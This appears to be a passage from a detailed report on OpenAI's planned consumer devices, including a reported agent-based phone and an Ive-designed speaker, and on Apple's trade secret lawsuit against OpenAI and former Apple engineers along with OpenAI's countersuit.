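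In November 2026, the Securities Times reported that FIH would assemble the phone, contradicting Kuo's claim about Luxshare. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* that another Chinese outlet, Cailian Press, expected the phone to reach the market in late 2027 or 2028. Luxshare would still supply components. A launch that late would make it hard to ship 30 million phones by the end of 2028. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order.

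### How a phone built around agents would work

An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps rather than only answering a question. Android Authority's *Is OpenAI Building a Smartphone?* gives the example of a text message inviting someone to a party. On an ordinary phone, the owner has to switch between apps to check the calendar for a clash and set a reminder. An agent with access to the messages and calendar could do all this after a single instruction. The home screen might show a list of tasks in progress instead of a grid of apps.

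Samsung's Galaxy S26 can already order an Uber in response to a spoken command. Its AI opens the Uber app and taps through the screens until it reaches the payment confirmation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Revolutionary AI Gadget Is… a Phone?*. Uber doesn't have to rebuild its service for this to work, but the agent can go wrong if Uber moves a button. The process is more reliable when a service accepts requests directly from the agent, but that requires the service's cooperation.

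Kuo expects OpenAI's phone to track what its owner is doing, manage the agent's memory and run small models itself, while sending harder requests to the cloud. Two AI processors would let the phone handle images and language at the same time. The camera's image processor, which Kuo considers the most important part of the specification, would help the AI interpret its surroundings. Other features would isolate processes from one another, a sensible precaution if an agent can read private messages and spend money.

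Kuo argues that OpenAI can offer a complete agent service only if it controls both the hardware and the operating system. On its own phone, OpenAI could set the rules that Apple and Google now set for ChatGPT. Kuo also expects OpenAI to bundle a subscription with the phone and invite developers to build for its agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Phone Built Around AI Agents*.

The Next Web reports that the European Union is preparing to make Google give rival assistants, including ChatGPT, the same system-level access on Android as its own. Even without making a phone, OpenAI could then get much of what it wants on phones that Europeans already own. OpenAI's own phone might also run Android. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Gizmodo that this was likely because Android already handles calls, networking, cameras and sound, and replacing all that would be "needless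 over-engineering".

Controlling the operating system wouldn't give OpenAI control over the services behind the apps. A bank would still have to approve a payment, and a shop may object to an agent that keeps customers from browsing. Many phone owners would also want to keep their familiar apps as a fallback, so "replacing apps" would probably mean opening them less often.

### A phone and the promise of less screen time

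When OpenAI bought io, Altman and Ive hoped their device would help people spend less time looking at screens. A phone seems at odds with that goal because it has a screen. The phone Kuo described would also continuously track its owner's location, activity and communications.

OpenAI could fairly reply that a phone with an agent could be less distracting than today's phones for errands, because someone who can book a restaurant in one sentence doesn't have to open four apps and see a dozen notifications. But people don't scroll through videos for an hour to get something done, so an agent wouldn't remove that temptation unless OpenAI also restricted entertainment apps, and then few people would buy the phone.

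The phone also changes the role OpenAI had in mind for its hardware, from a "third core device" that people buy in addition to an iPhone to a replacement for the iPhone. A phone makes more commercial sense than another gadget. The Rabbit R1, a $199 AI gadget, attracted 100,000 preorders but had only 5,000 active users five months later. The Next Web argues that it failed because it did nothing a phone couldn't already do. OpenAI's phone would avoid that problem, and it could also serve as a hub for glasses or earbuds. However, it is a worse match for what Ive said he wanted.

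It therefore matters whether Ive is involved in the phone, but the evidence is poor. TechInsights' *OpenAI's Smartphone Push* (2026), the summary of a market research firm's analysis, describes the phone as "developed in partnership with Jony Ive's LoveFrom design firm" but gives no evidence for this. PhoneArena took Kuo's report to mean that OpenAI and Ive had changed their minds about phones. The Next Web treats the phone as separate from the Ive project, while eMarketer's *OpenAI's agent-first smartphone could jump-start its foray into devices* says it is unclear whether they are the same.

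Neither Ive nor OpenAI has said that he is designing a phone. His involvement is only an inference from LoveFrom's role. LoveFrom sets the look of all of OpenAI's devices, so it would be odd for OpenAI to give its most visible product to another designer.

### How well supported each product is

| Support | Product | Original sources | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | Phone | Kuo; Securities Times; Cailian Press | Launch in late 2027 or 2028 |
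| Several independent sources | Pocket-sized device without a screen | The Information; The Wall Street Journal | Probably became the speaker |
| One source | Glasses | The Information | Mass production unlikely before 2028 |
| One source | Lamp | The Information | Prototypes, no launch date |
| One source, plus court filings that show interest | Earbuds | Report relayed by The Decoder; filings in the iyO lawsuit | Possible, no date |
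| Contradicted or dropped | Neck-worn device | Kuo | At odds with what Altman and Tan said |
| Contradicted or dropped | Pin and voice recorder | The Information | Missing from its February 2026 report |

Only one source had reported the phone until November. The Chinese reports seem to be independent of Kuo's because they differ from his on who will assemble the phone. But all three accounts rely on people in the supply chain, so they are better evidence that OpenAI has ordered work on a phone than that it will sell one.

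Many outlets have mentioned the glasses, but the detailed claims come from The Information. It reported on the glasses twice, five months apart, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't abandoned the idea in between. The February report didn't mention the pin or the recorder, which is weak evidence against them. OpenAI may have cancelled them, or the report's source may not have known about them.

### Why a prototype may never go on sale

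A company orders prototypes partly to find out whether it should make the product at all. It may learn that the battery runs down too quickly, the parts cost too much or people feel silly wearing it. It can also ask suppliers for samples of several competing designs and choose only one. The io team considered wearable designs along with many others, so suppliers could have handled a real pendant prototype that was only one of the options.

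A supplier also sees only part of the project. A company that makes camera modules knows their size and how many were ordered, but may have to guess which product they are for, and the customer doesn't have to explain why it has stopped ordering. Even finished hardware is no use until the software is ready, which is a particular risk for a phone that depends on agents to handle its owner's messages and money.

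An assembly order like the one FIH has reportedly won is a stronger sign, since OpenAI would normally negotiate one only after deciding roughly what to build. OpenAI could still cancel the order, though it would probably have to pay for some of the factory's preparations.

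## Apple's trade secret lawsuit and OpenAI's countersuit

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, accusing it of using former Apple employees to obtain confidential information about hardware. Apple filed the 41-page complaint, *Apple v. Liu*, in federal court in San Jose. The defendants are Chang Liu, Tang Tan, io Products, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the commercial OpenAI Group PBC.

Ive is not a defendant, and his name appears in the complaint only in two web addresses in the footnotes. The complaint doesn't name LoveFrom. But Apple alleges that Tan met "OpenAI or its collaborators" in the months before he left Apple. According to Gurman, Tan was already working with Ive by then, so Ive is probably one of the collaborators.

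Apple doesn't sue often, and its past targets, such as Samsung, were already selling competing products, as Big Technology's *Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI makes serious claims. Will they matter?* points out. None of the devices Ive is designing was on sale, so Apple couldn't buy one and take it apart to look for its own technology. Apple's evidence came mainly from messages and files on laptops it had issued to employees.

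The two companies are also partners, since Apple builds ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Apple says the partnership agreement is unrelated to the lawsuit.

### What Apple has to prove

Apple brought four of its six claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. In the other two, it alleges that Liu and Tan broke the confidentiality agreements they signed when they worked at Apple.

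Under the act, Apple has to show that it owns a trade secret. To qualify, information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. The information must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for an iPhone.

Apple then has to show that a defendant acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft or persuading someone to break a confidentiality agreement, or used or disclosed it without permission. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that this was wrong. Taking a competitor's product apart to work out its secret is lawful, as is arriving at the same idea independently.

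Apple could win by proving improper acquisition alone, without showing that any of its secrets ended up in an OpenAI device. But proof of use would greatly affect what it wins. Apple wants compensation for its losses and for whatever the defendants gained, and the court can add up to twice those damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Apple also wants an injunction against using the secrets.

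Hiring Apple's engineers is not in itself unlawful. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said the case could be "very big" but that California allows a company to hire hundreds of a competitor's employees, according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He thought OpenAI would have a problem if the employees had taken confidential documents and the company was using them. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, courts also cannot bar people from a new job merely because of what they know.

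It is less clear what an engineer may do with knowledge that isn't in a document. Apple's list of secrets includes "negative know-how", which is what it has learned from failed approaches. An engineer who saw a battery design fail at Apple is unlikely to try it again at OpenAI, and probably couldn't forget the failure if asked to.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in early August, arguing that Apple had never properly identified a protectable secret. The complaint describes the alleged secrets broadly, in five categories that range from circuit design to relations with suppliers. Apple could not reasonably include the details in a public document, but on 3 August it gave the defendants a list of 104 alleged secrets. Apple replied to the motion that OpenAI was raising factual disputes that the court should resolve after the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to MacRumors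 (2026).

OpenAI has also argued that Apple failed to protect its secrets. This could matter because trade secret law requires owners to take "reasonable measures" to keep their information secret, and an authentication bug let a former employee into Apple's files. But the law doesn't require perfect security, and Apple says it uses confidentiality agreements, annual training, locked buildings and project files that only assigned staff can open. An attorney interviewed for AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) doubted that OpenAI's argument would work.

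### Liu's access to Apple's files

Liu left Apple on 22 January 2026 and, according to the complaint, kept at least one company laptop. Around 9 February he discovered that the bug still let him into Apple's online file storage. He told Alyssa Peng, a colleague still at Apple, that this was "so funny". Over several weeks he downloaded dozens of files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages of technical material and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards.

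Apple also alleges that Peng sent Liu regular updates on confidential projects while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. He allegedly told her which material to study before her OpenAI interview and how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team", and told her to continue their conversation on LINE, a private messaging app. Peng, who is not a defendant, joined OpenAI in April.

OpenAI replies that Apple employees were asking Liu for help, and the messages it published support this. In January Liu helped a former colleague copy his work notes so that Apple's team could keep using them. The colleague sent him technical questions in February and March, and on 5 March Liu explained where to find a diagram in a shared team folder. Another person in that conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

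At least one Apple employee sought Liu's help for six weeks after he left. The colleague wanted to know where files were and what they meant, but nobody in the published messages asks Liu to download Apple's files for himself. His joke to Peng also doesn't seem like an attempt to help Apple.

The defence also says Liu's devices may have downloaded the files by syncing without his knowledge, according to Cult of Mac. OpenAI adds that former Apple employees often keep access to files they don't want because Apple fails to shut it off. Syncing could account for some files, but Apple says Liu selected what he downloaded and sent Peng links to particular folders. Server logs should help establish which account is right.

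#### The objection about personal messages

OpenAI and the two men say Apple's lawsuit depended on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple, The Straits Times reports. Apple says the messages were left on its work laptops.

The messages OpenAI published suggest how both descriptions could be accurate. On 27 January Liu told his former colleague to keep his account on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, connected to a laptop at Apple while copying files. He suggested signing out of iMessage because messages about his new employer might otherwise appear on the laptop. The colleague signed out of the account a few days later. Liu sent his joke about the file storage in February, and Apple says it found that message on a colleague's work laptop.

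Apple may not have had the right to read a former employee's private conversations just because they had synced to its computer, but civil courts don't usually exclude evidence for that reason alone. Apple has since obtained one of Liu's computers from his lawyers, so its case no longer depends only on what it found itself.

### Apple parts at job interviews

Apple alleges that OpenAI used job interviews to extract secrets. Its evidence includes instructions for candidates to bring "Actual parts" for "show and tell", such as batteries, circuit boards and back glass in different colours. One candidate was surprised that people had brought parts and "didn't know we could take those from the office". OpenAI also asked candidates for prototypes, computer-aided design files, slides about their recent work and an explanation of how they chose and dealt with suppliers.

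Some of this could be harmless. Designers often bring examples of their work to interviews, and a battery from an iPhone on sale is not secret, since anyone can buy the phone and open it. The complaint doesn't specify whether any of the parts came from unreleased products. A request for prototypes is harder to defend because prototypes are usually not public.

The allegation about Tan's questions is more serious. He allegedly used an internal code name to ask one candidate about an unannounced product, saying "What's the plan". Another candidate took screenshots of files about a secret project and downloaded other files in the hours before an interview, and Tan asked about the same project in that interview. Tan had left Apple two years before Liu, so if he was asking about current plans, he was seeking information he could not have remembered from his own job.

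OpenAI responds that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. That doesn't explain why candidates should bring parts, but such an instruction in writing would help OpenAI show that any leak was against its wishes. Apple says it has seen no evidence that OpenAI took meaningful steps to prevent disclosures during the interviews.

### Advice on leaving Apple

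Apple alleges that Tan kept or obtained an Apple document for managers, marked "Need to Know", about security checks for departing employees. It says he and his OpenAI colleagues shared the document with new hires before they resigned from Apple, and that OpenAI staff called it "a checklist that Tang put together".

OpenAI also allegedly advised Apple employees not to name their next employer or sign anything at the exit interview, and to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple immediately removes a departing employee. Apple thinks the advice was meant to give them more time with its files.

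According to Cult of Mac, the defence says Tan wanted new hires to follow Apple's security procedures correctly. This is possible, although Apple could have explained its own procedures. An employment lawyer might give similar advice about signing documents to anyone changing jobs.

Apple's account of the motive is a little inconsistent. Apple complains that OpenAI helped departing employees stay for the usual two weeks, but also that people leaving for OpenAI failed to give two weeks' notice. These could be different employees, but someone who leaves immediately has less time to copy files.

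### The metal finish and the battery supplier

Apple says it spent many years developing multi-step techniques that give its products their look and feel. A partner company does some of this work under contracts that prohibit it from doing the same for anyone else. Apple alleges that OpenAI, directly or through io, had the partner use one of these techniques for OpenAI's benefit and misled the partner into thinking Apple had agreed.

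If Apple can prove its allegation about metal finishing, it may be the most damaging of the original allegations for the devices, because OpenAI would have received objects made with the secret process. But the complaint quotes no messages or documents about it and doesn't identify the partner. OpenAI's public reply in August didn't mention metal finishing and only denied in general terms that it has or wants Apple's secrets.

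Apple alleges that OpenAI also approached a supplier that works on power and batteries, using internal Apple terms and asking questions that only insiders would know to ask. Engineers who have spent 20 years at Apple would naturally use its vocabulary with a familiar supplier, so to win on this point, Apple will need to show that the questions revealed secret information or were meant to obtain it.

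### The request for an injunction

Apple asked the court on 3 August for a preliminary injunction and faster access to evidence. It said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

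Apple argued that the matter was urgent because its secrets might "get embedded in" OpenAI's products, leaving Apple to compete against its own technology (Fortune, 2026). A judge can't simply order engineers to give back a secret once they have built it into a circuit board.

OpenAI had already accepted three of Apple's five requests, including one to preserve evidence. The two sides disagreed about whether Apple could have experts inspect OpenAI's devices and accounts, and whether OpenAI had to search its own systems for Apple's information, according to 9to5Mac.

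Apple also said it had sent OpenAI a letter in February and received no answer. OpenAI countered that Apple's lawyer, Gabriel Gross, had confused OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, with a former Apple employee named Wang, and had thanked Chang for a phone call that never took place.

Gross did make that mistake, and apologised the next day. But Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple's Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that the original letter had gone to Chang, the right person, who never answered Apple's lawyers. OpenAI also maintains that Apple said it was "resolving any issues". In the published email, those words describe Wang's offer to cooperate, so they were hardly an assurance that Apple had no further complaint against OpenAI.

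OpenAI has a better point when it says that Apple didn't raise the lawsuit's specific allegations in February and then went silent for five months. Apple replies that its investigation was at an early stage, which is plausible because Liu was still downloading files around then.

### The dispute over destroyed evidence

On 31 August, OpenAI formally opposed the injunction and called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making", according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating* (2026). The same day, Apple told the court what its experts had found on the MacBook from Liu's lawyers.

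The filing quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu's MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) alleges that Liu used a confidential Apple circuit schematic in his work at OpenAI and that others there knew he still had access to Apple's storage. It also alleges that when Liu learned Apple was investigating him, he sent an OpenAI colleague instructions for destroying evidence, and that she agreed to follow them. Liu had an AI agent run simulations of the schematic, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI*.

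The schematic matters because Apple previously had much stronger evidence that Liu took files than that he used them. Apple's fourth finding is weaker. Liu had mentioned using a tool at OpenAI with the same name as an internal Apple tool, but the filing doesn't establish that the tool itself was on the laptop.

The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu used an alleged trade secret file with any AI platform. The defendants also pointed out that Apple wasn't arguing that Liu or Peng had deleted anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple's expert concluded that in June Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to use them more. Restoring a device normally erases it, and later use can overwrite any remaining traces.

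An instruction to destroy evidence could seriously hurt Liu with a jury, even if nobody followed it. It would hurt OpenAI less unless Apple showed that OpenAI's managers knew about it.

### Judge Davila's October orders

On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for faster disclosure. He found Apple's concern about losing logs and other digital traces "well-taken", but didn't decide which side's expert was right.

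The defendants had 14 days to produce the copies they had already made of devices for the case, the LINE conversations between Liu and Peng since January, and documents that OpenAI used to interview candidates from Apple for its hardware group. They had five days to produce material they had already collected. Davila also let Apple question Liu, Tan, Peng, and representatives of OpenAI and io under oath.

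Davila refused to order faster disclosure of all OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, leaving it to the ordinary exchange of evidence. He postponed a decision on requests for "Apple Originated Information" because the term was too vague. OpenAI had accused Apple of wanting to "rummage" through a competitor's files, an accusation he found "not entirely frivolous". Later that month he ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its employees' devices and tools and about its recruitment, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

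Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's request for an injunction, and OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets it seemingly admits* (2026). On 16 October he approved an agreement between the two sides, which made Apple's request moot.

The defendants agreed not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and not to destroy evidence. They also agreed to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold Apple information (The Dispute Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). The copies cover the devices of 14 employees (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

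The agreement doesn't decide whether anyone took a trade secret. A company can promise not to use something it denies having, so OpenAI's promise need not be the near-admission that AppleInsider's headline suggests. Apple got most of what it had asked for in August, including inspections that OpenAI had resisted, and OpenAI avoided a finding that Apple would probably win.

### OpenAI's countersuit

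On 14 October, two days before Davila approved the agreement, OpenAI told the court that one of its former employees had taken files to Apple. It filed formal claims on 27 November. io Products, Tan and Liu joined OpenAI in making the 12 claims, according to Faisal (2026), in *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104*.

OpenAI alleges that the employee, whom Apple rehired after six months, sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. It suspects he may have joined to steal them. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's information and, according to Bot Mutiny, told the court that it couldn't find any.

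If the employee did send himself OpenAI's files, that would be good evidence that he took them, but not that Apple received or used them. Similarly, Apple alleges that engineers emailed its files to themselves before joining OpenAI, which would not by itself show that OpenAI received or used them.

OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressuring their shared suppliers. Unlawful pressure may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary reminder of a contract. Apple's agreements with its metal-finishing partner, for example, reserve certain facilities for Apple's work. A supplier that turned OpenAI away because of such a clause might look intimidated even if it was only following its contract.

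OpenAI also says that Apple encourages employees to work on personal Apple devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work data from personal data when they resign, and then uses its continuing access to "monitor and ensnare" them. Liu's messages show that his iCloud account contained Apple work and that former colleagues used it after he left. But he gave one of them permission, so the messages don't show Apple management spying on him.

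Apple called the countersuit "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own case.

### The list grows to 481

Apple asked on 30 November to replace its complaint with a longer one. It now alleges that OpenAI took at least 481 secrets, including some about product strategy, costs, sales and personnel, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are 'Tip' of Iceberg* (2026). The August list had less than a quarter as many. However, one important process could matter more than hundreds of minor documents, and a judge may reject many of the items.

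The new complaint focuses on Tan. Apple alleges that in late January 2024, shortly before he left, he used its Migration Assistant program to copy his work MacBook onto a personal one. The copy contained tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account. The files included mock-ups of possible future products, component costs, and lists of employees' salaries and ratings, Faisal reports.

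Migration Assistant is an ordinary way to set up a new computer, so Tan might have copied everything without looking for particular files. Even so, he would have a large amount of Apple's information. It would be much more useful to a new hardware company than Liu's circuit-board presentation, because it covered what Apple planned to make, what its parts cost and whom a competitor might want to hire.

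Tan swore on 30 August that he had taken "diligent steps" to remove Apple's information from his personal devices. Apple calls his account "plainly false" and alleges that he tried to conceal what he had done. Removing the files wouldn't rule out that he had once copied them, so the dispute is likely to depend on what he kept, for how long, and whether he opened it after leaving.

As of 2 December, Davila had not decided whether to accept the new complaint. If he accepts it, the defendants will have 30 days to respond after Apple files it. According to Faisal, the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

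### Effect on the devices

The October agreement doesn't prevent OpenAI from launching a device, as long as OpenAI doesn't use Apple's confidential information. OpenAI has said that it won't ship the first one before the end of February 2027, so the device could be on sale for more than four months before the trial begins. Apple could ask for another injunction in the meantime, and it would have a stronger case than it had in August if it had evidence that a particular component relied on its secrets.

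The law firm Lowenstein Sandler has warned that the claims could disrupt OpenAI's hardware plans. It also advises companies to impose strict controls when they share suppliers with a competitor, so that one customer's secrets don't reach another.

The disruption would depend on which trade secret was involved. OpenAI could probably change a metal finish without touching the electronics, though even that would be unwelcome for a product whose appeal depends partly on Ive's design. Replacing a circuit based on Liu's schematic would be more disruptive, since a new board would need further testing and might not fit the case. Courts can also limit an injunction to the length of the head start that a secret provided, which would delay the product rather than ban it permanently.

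OpenAI could make changes more cheaply now than after building a large stock. But it would have to know which parts were at risk, and it says it isn't using any of Apple's secrets.

The evidence that the lawsuit has scared off suppliers and recruits remains thin. Gurman reported that it has, and OpenAI makes a similar claim in its countersuit, but neither gives the number of suppliers or candidates lost. OpenAI would also benefit in court from showing that Apple had harmed it.

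The case must at least be taking up time. OpenAI's chief hardware officer has to prepare for questioning under oath in the months before his first launch, and iyO is also suing him. Interviewers now have good reason to avoid asking candidates about their Apple work in any detail, which will make it harder to judge candidates' ability.

### What the filings reveal about the products

In an October filing, OpenAI said it "is developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era" and had "no need or desire" for Apple's secrets. In its November filing, it described AI-enabled personal electronic devices that could "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf".

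These statements are on the record, unlike the press reports about a speaker. The second is revealing because OpenAI had previously presented its hardware as a companion to the iPhone and MacBook. A direct competitor could well be a phone. But OpenAI needs to show that it competes with Apple to argue that Apple is suppressing competition, so the phrase is poor evidence for any particular product.

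OpenAI also disclosed that the rehired employee had access to specific information about a new device and to a roadmap for later hardware. OpenAI has therefore planned products beyond the first one in some detail, though its public statements about the filing don't identify them. According to Davila's October order, OpenAI's consumer hardware division includes a robotics group, so the division may be working on more than the speaker, phone and wearables described in press reports.

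Apple's allegations provide weaker clues. If OpenAI did approach suppliers about metal finishes and batteries, it was probably considering a battery-powered metal device. That matches the speaker Gurman described, but it would also match almost any phone.

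## What Greg Brockman confirmed in July 2026

In a video interview that appeared at the end of July 2026, Greg Brockman told Joanna Stern, formerly of The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI is "building a family of devices" and that people should expect them soon. He spent about a minute and a half on the subject. The interview came out less than three weeks after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets.

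Brockman called talking "a far more natural way to interact with a machine", The Next Web reported. He thought people would speak rather than type for the "vast majority" of tasks, according to *The Verge*'s *OpenAI president says it’s ‘building a family of devices’*.

He was less definite about OpenAI's own hardware. When Stern asked whether it needed a screen, he answered "we'll just have to see", as quoted in T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show*. Nothing Brockman said points to speakers in particular, but T3 guessed from his answer that Ive was designing several speakers, one with a screen.

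Brockman would not confirm the speaker, a wearable or a release date. According to Android Authority's *Not just one* (2026), he said only that OpenAI wanted to make very useful devices that people would want in their lives.

Brockman said of Apple's lawsuit, "We have no interest in other companies' trade secrets," and added that OpenAI was "plenty innovative". He wouldn't discuss the case further. His statement about what OpenAI wants doesn't address most of the allegations, because much of Apple's complaint is about what particular employees took and did.

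### "Family of devices" since May 2025

The Next Web wrote that the interview put OpenAI's hardware ambitions on the record. They had been on the record for 14 months, in almost the same words:

- 21 May 2025: In the film about the purchase of io, Altman spoke of "a family of devices". He and Ive hoped to share their work in 2026.
- Early October 2025: Ive told Altman at an event in San Francisco that "we're designing a family of products", Fortune (2025) reported. They had "15 to 20 really compelling product ideas", and the challenge was to focus.
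- 20 November 2025: Altman and Ive gave a joint interview to Laurene Powell Jobs. Ive thought people would see the devices in "even less than" two years, according to Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025).
- 18 December 2025: Altman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI was making a family of devices, not just one, according to The Star's *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI’s upcoming devices* (2025).
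- 19 January 2026: Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Davos that the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year.
- 9 February 2026: OpenAI told a court that the first device would not ship before the end of February 2027.
- 27 April 2026: Altman posted that it was time to rethink how people design operating systems and user interfaces, according to *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 极客公园.
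- End of July 2026: Brockman told Stern about the "family of devices" and said to expect them soon.
- October 2026: OpenAI told the court in Apple's case that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

Brockman therefore added little new information. He confirmed that OpenAI was still planning several products after Apple sued, and he gave the company's first spoken answer to the lawsuit in an interview about its devices. His timing, "soon", was vaguer than the forecast Lehane had given six months earlier.

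Ive said in October that the team had 15 to 20 serious ideas. A team with that many ideas will make prototypes of a lot of them, which helps to explain why the press has described a pin, a lamp, a voice recorder and many other devices.

The November interview was the longest public conversation about what the devices should be like. Deseret News (2025) reported that Altman compared using today's gadgets to walking through Times Square and hoped the new one would feel like "sitting in the most beautiful cabin by a lake". Ive said he loved solutions that seem "almost naive in their simplicity". BGR's *Sam Altman And Jony Ive Reveal Their iPhone-Killer Could Debut By 2027* reported that Altman called the work on the first prototype "jaw-dropping good". Powell Jobs was a friendly interviewer whose company, Emerson Collective, hosted the event and reportedly backed the project.

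Altman also promised "contextual awareness" of the user's whole life. The quiet-cabin calm he described depends on collecting a great deal of data, because a device can hold back an unimportant message only if it has processed the message and has some information about what its owner is doing.

Around September 2026, Brockman gave Stratechery a much longer interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He repeated that people were typing less and talking more to their computers, but he didn't discuss the consumer devices. OpenAI has kept the hardware project, though Brockman said it had cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it had to concentrate on fewer things.

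Altman may have said more in private. *Sam Altman (OpenAI) quiere que Samsung le ayude a crear el sucesor* (Miranda, 2026) summarises a Financial News report that Altman met Samsung executives in late October and proposed building a device together, an AI companion that would anticipate its owner's needs and eventually replace the smartphone. He also reportedly told them that OpenAI's first product would be a small speaker without a screen that fits in the palm of a hand. Miranda treats this as confirmation of the speaker, but it is a second-hand account of a private meeting, so the speaker is still not confirmed on the record.

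### No unveiling by early December

OpenAI had not unveiled a device from the Ive project by early December 2026. In *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, published in Fortune on 26 November, Edwards (2026) wrote that it was "not obvious" what such a device would look like or even do. No unveiling was reported in the days that followed.

OpenAI could still meet Lehane's window, which runs to the end of December. He called the second half of 2026 the "most likely" time and didn't commit to putting anything on sale that year. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) reports that in July, Bloomberg's sources also expected an unveiling in 2026 and a release in 2027, but warned that the timetable could change.

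Those two dates are compatible, because companies often show a new kind of product months before they sell it. Apple did this with two of Ive's best-known designs, showing the iPhone in January 2007 and selling it from that June, and showing the Apple Watch in September 2014 and selling it from the following April. An unveiling in December 2026 and first deliveries in March 2027 would be only three months apart.

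One reason to unveil a product before mass production is that it becomes harder to keep secret afterward. Photographs tend to leak once a factory starts making thousands of units, and wireless products need approval from regulators, whose records can reveal them. By unveiling the product first, a company can explain it in its own words, take orders before deciding how many to make, and give other developers time to connect their services.

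An early unveiling would not hurt sales of an older model, because OpenAI does not have one. But it would give competitors a few months to study the idea, and a long wait would let expectations grow. If OpenAI misses December, it could show the device early in 2027 and still ship it that spring.

### The case for voice

Brockman made a fuller case for voice on 23 July, at a meeting with journalists on the day OpenAI added ChatGPT Voice to its desktop app. He said voice brings the computer closer to its user, who no longer has to "contort" around the machine. He called clicking and typing "a phase" and said that a hundred years ago "no one did this kind of stuff". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, sympathised but found it hard to imagine editing a text closely or reviewing code by voice alone. She wrote that it is sometimes easier to think a problem through in writing.

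Brockman's history is also slightly wrong. Offices in 1926 were full of typewriters, and people who had a typist could have dictated instead. Typing has lasted because it is quiet and exact, and lets the writer stop to think.

His better argument is the quality of the new models. GPT-Live handles interruptions better and passes questions to OpenAI's best text models, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). Before GPT-Live, OpenAI's researchers believed that its audio models were slower and less accurate than its text models, and relatively few ChatGPT users chose voice, according to *OpenAI reorganizes some teams to build audio-based AI hardware products*, which cites The Information's reporting. Perhaps the other users avoided voice because it worked poorly and will switch now, or they may just prefer text.

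Dictation is already popular in some offices. Forlini reports that people at 450 of the 500 largest US companies use Wispr Flow, a dictation program, and that the investment firm Menlo Ventures has put microphones on four desks. But these people speak to a computer and then read what it produces. Most people talk much faster than they type, and they read faster than anyone talks. A microphone and a screen are therefore the quickest combination for many tasks, and every phone and laptop has both.

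Brockman's argument supports better voice software more than new hardware. He made it at the launch of a feature for ordinary computers. To justify a separate device, OpenAI needs to offer something that a phone or laptop can't.

### Data that Apple won't share

Tony Fadell thinks the missing thing is data. Fadell, whom Edwards calls the "father of the iPod", worked with Ive at Apple and later founded Nest Labs. He told Edwards at a conference in Lisbon that OpenAI has to build products because it "cannot get contextual information out of the phone".

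An AI model can give better, faster answers with data on its user's location and surroundings. A phone has the sensors to collect that data, but Apple's privacy rules keep OpenAI from using them freely, so OpenAI has to put its own microphones, cameras and location sensor into another product. Fadell also thinks OpenAI wants to run simple tasks on the customer's device instead of its own servers, which Apple might not allow on iPhones.

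He expects "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen". The device would collect data from its surroundings and send it over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, through the owner's phone, to AI agents in the cloud or in an app. On this view, it hardly matters whether the product is a speaker, a pendant or a pen, because each is a way to collect context.

Fadell overstates how closed the iPhone is. Users can already let ChatGPT use their camera, microphone and location. Apple mainly prevents constant data collection. For example, an app can't film while the phone is locked or read messages in other apps. These limits wouldn't matter for a device that only answers questions, but they are a serious obstacle to the awareness of a user's "whole life" that Altman promised.

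His companion device would also depend partly on Apple if it sent its data through an iPhone, because Apple sets the rules for the connection and the app. A speaker with its own Wi-Fi connection would avoid this, but it would collect little data about what its owner does outside the house.

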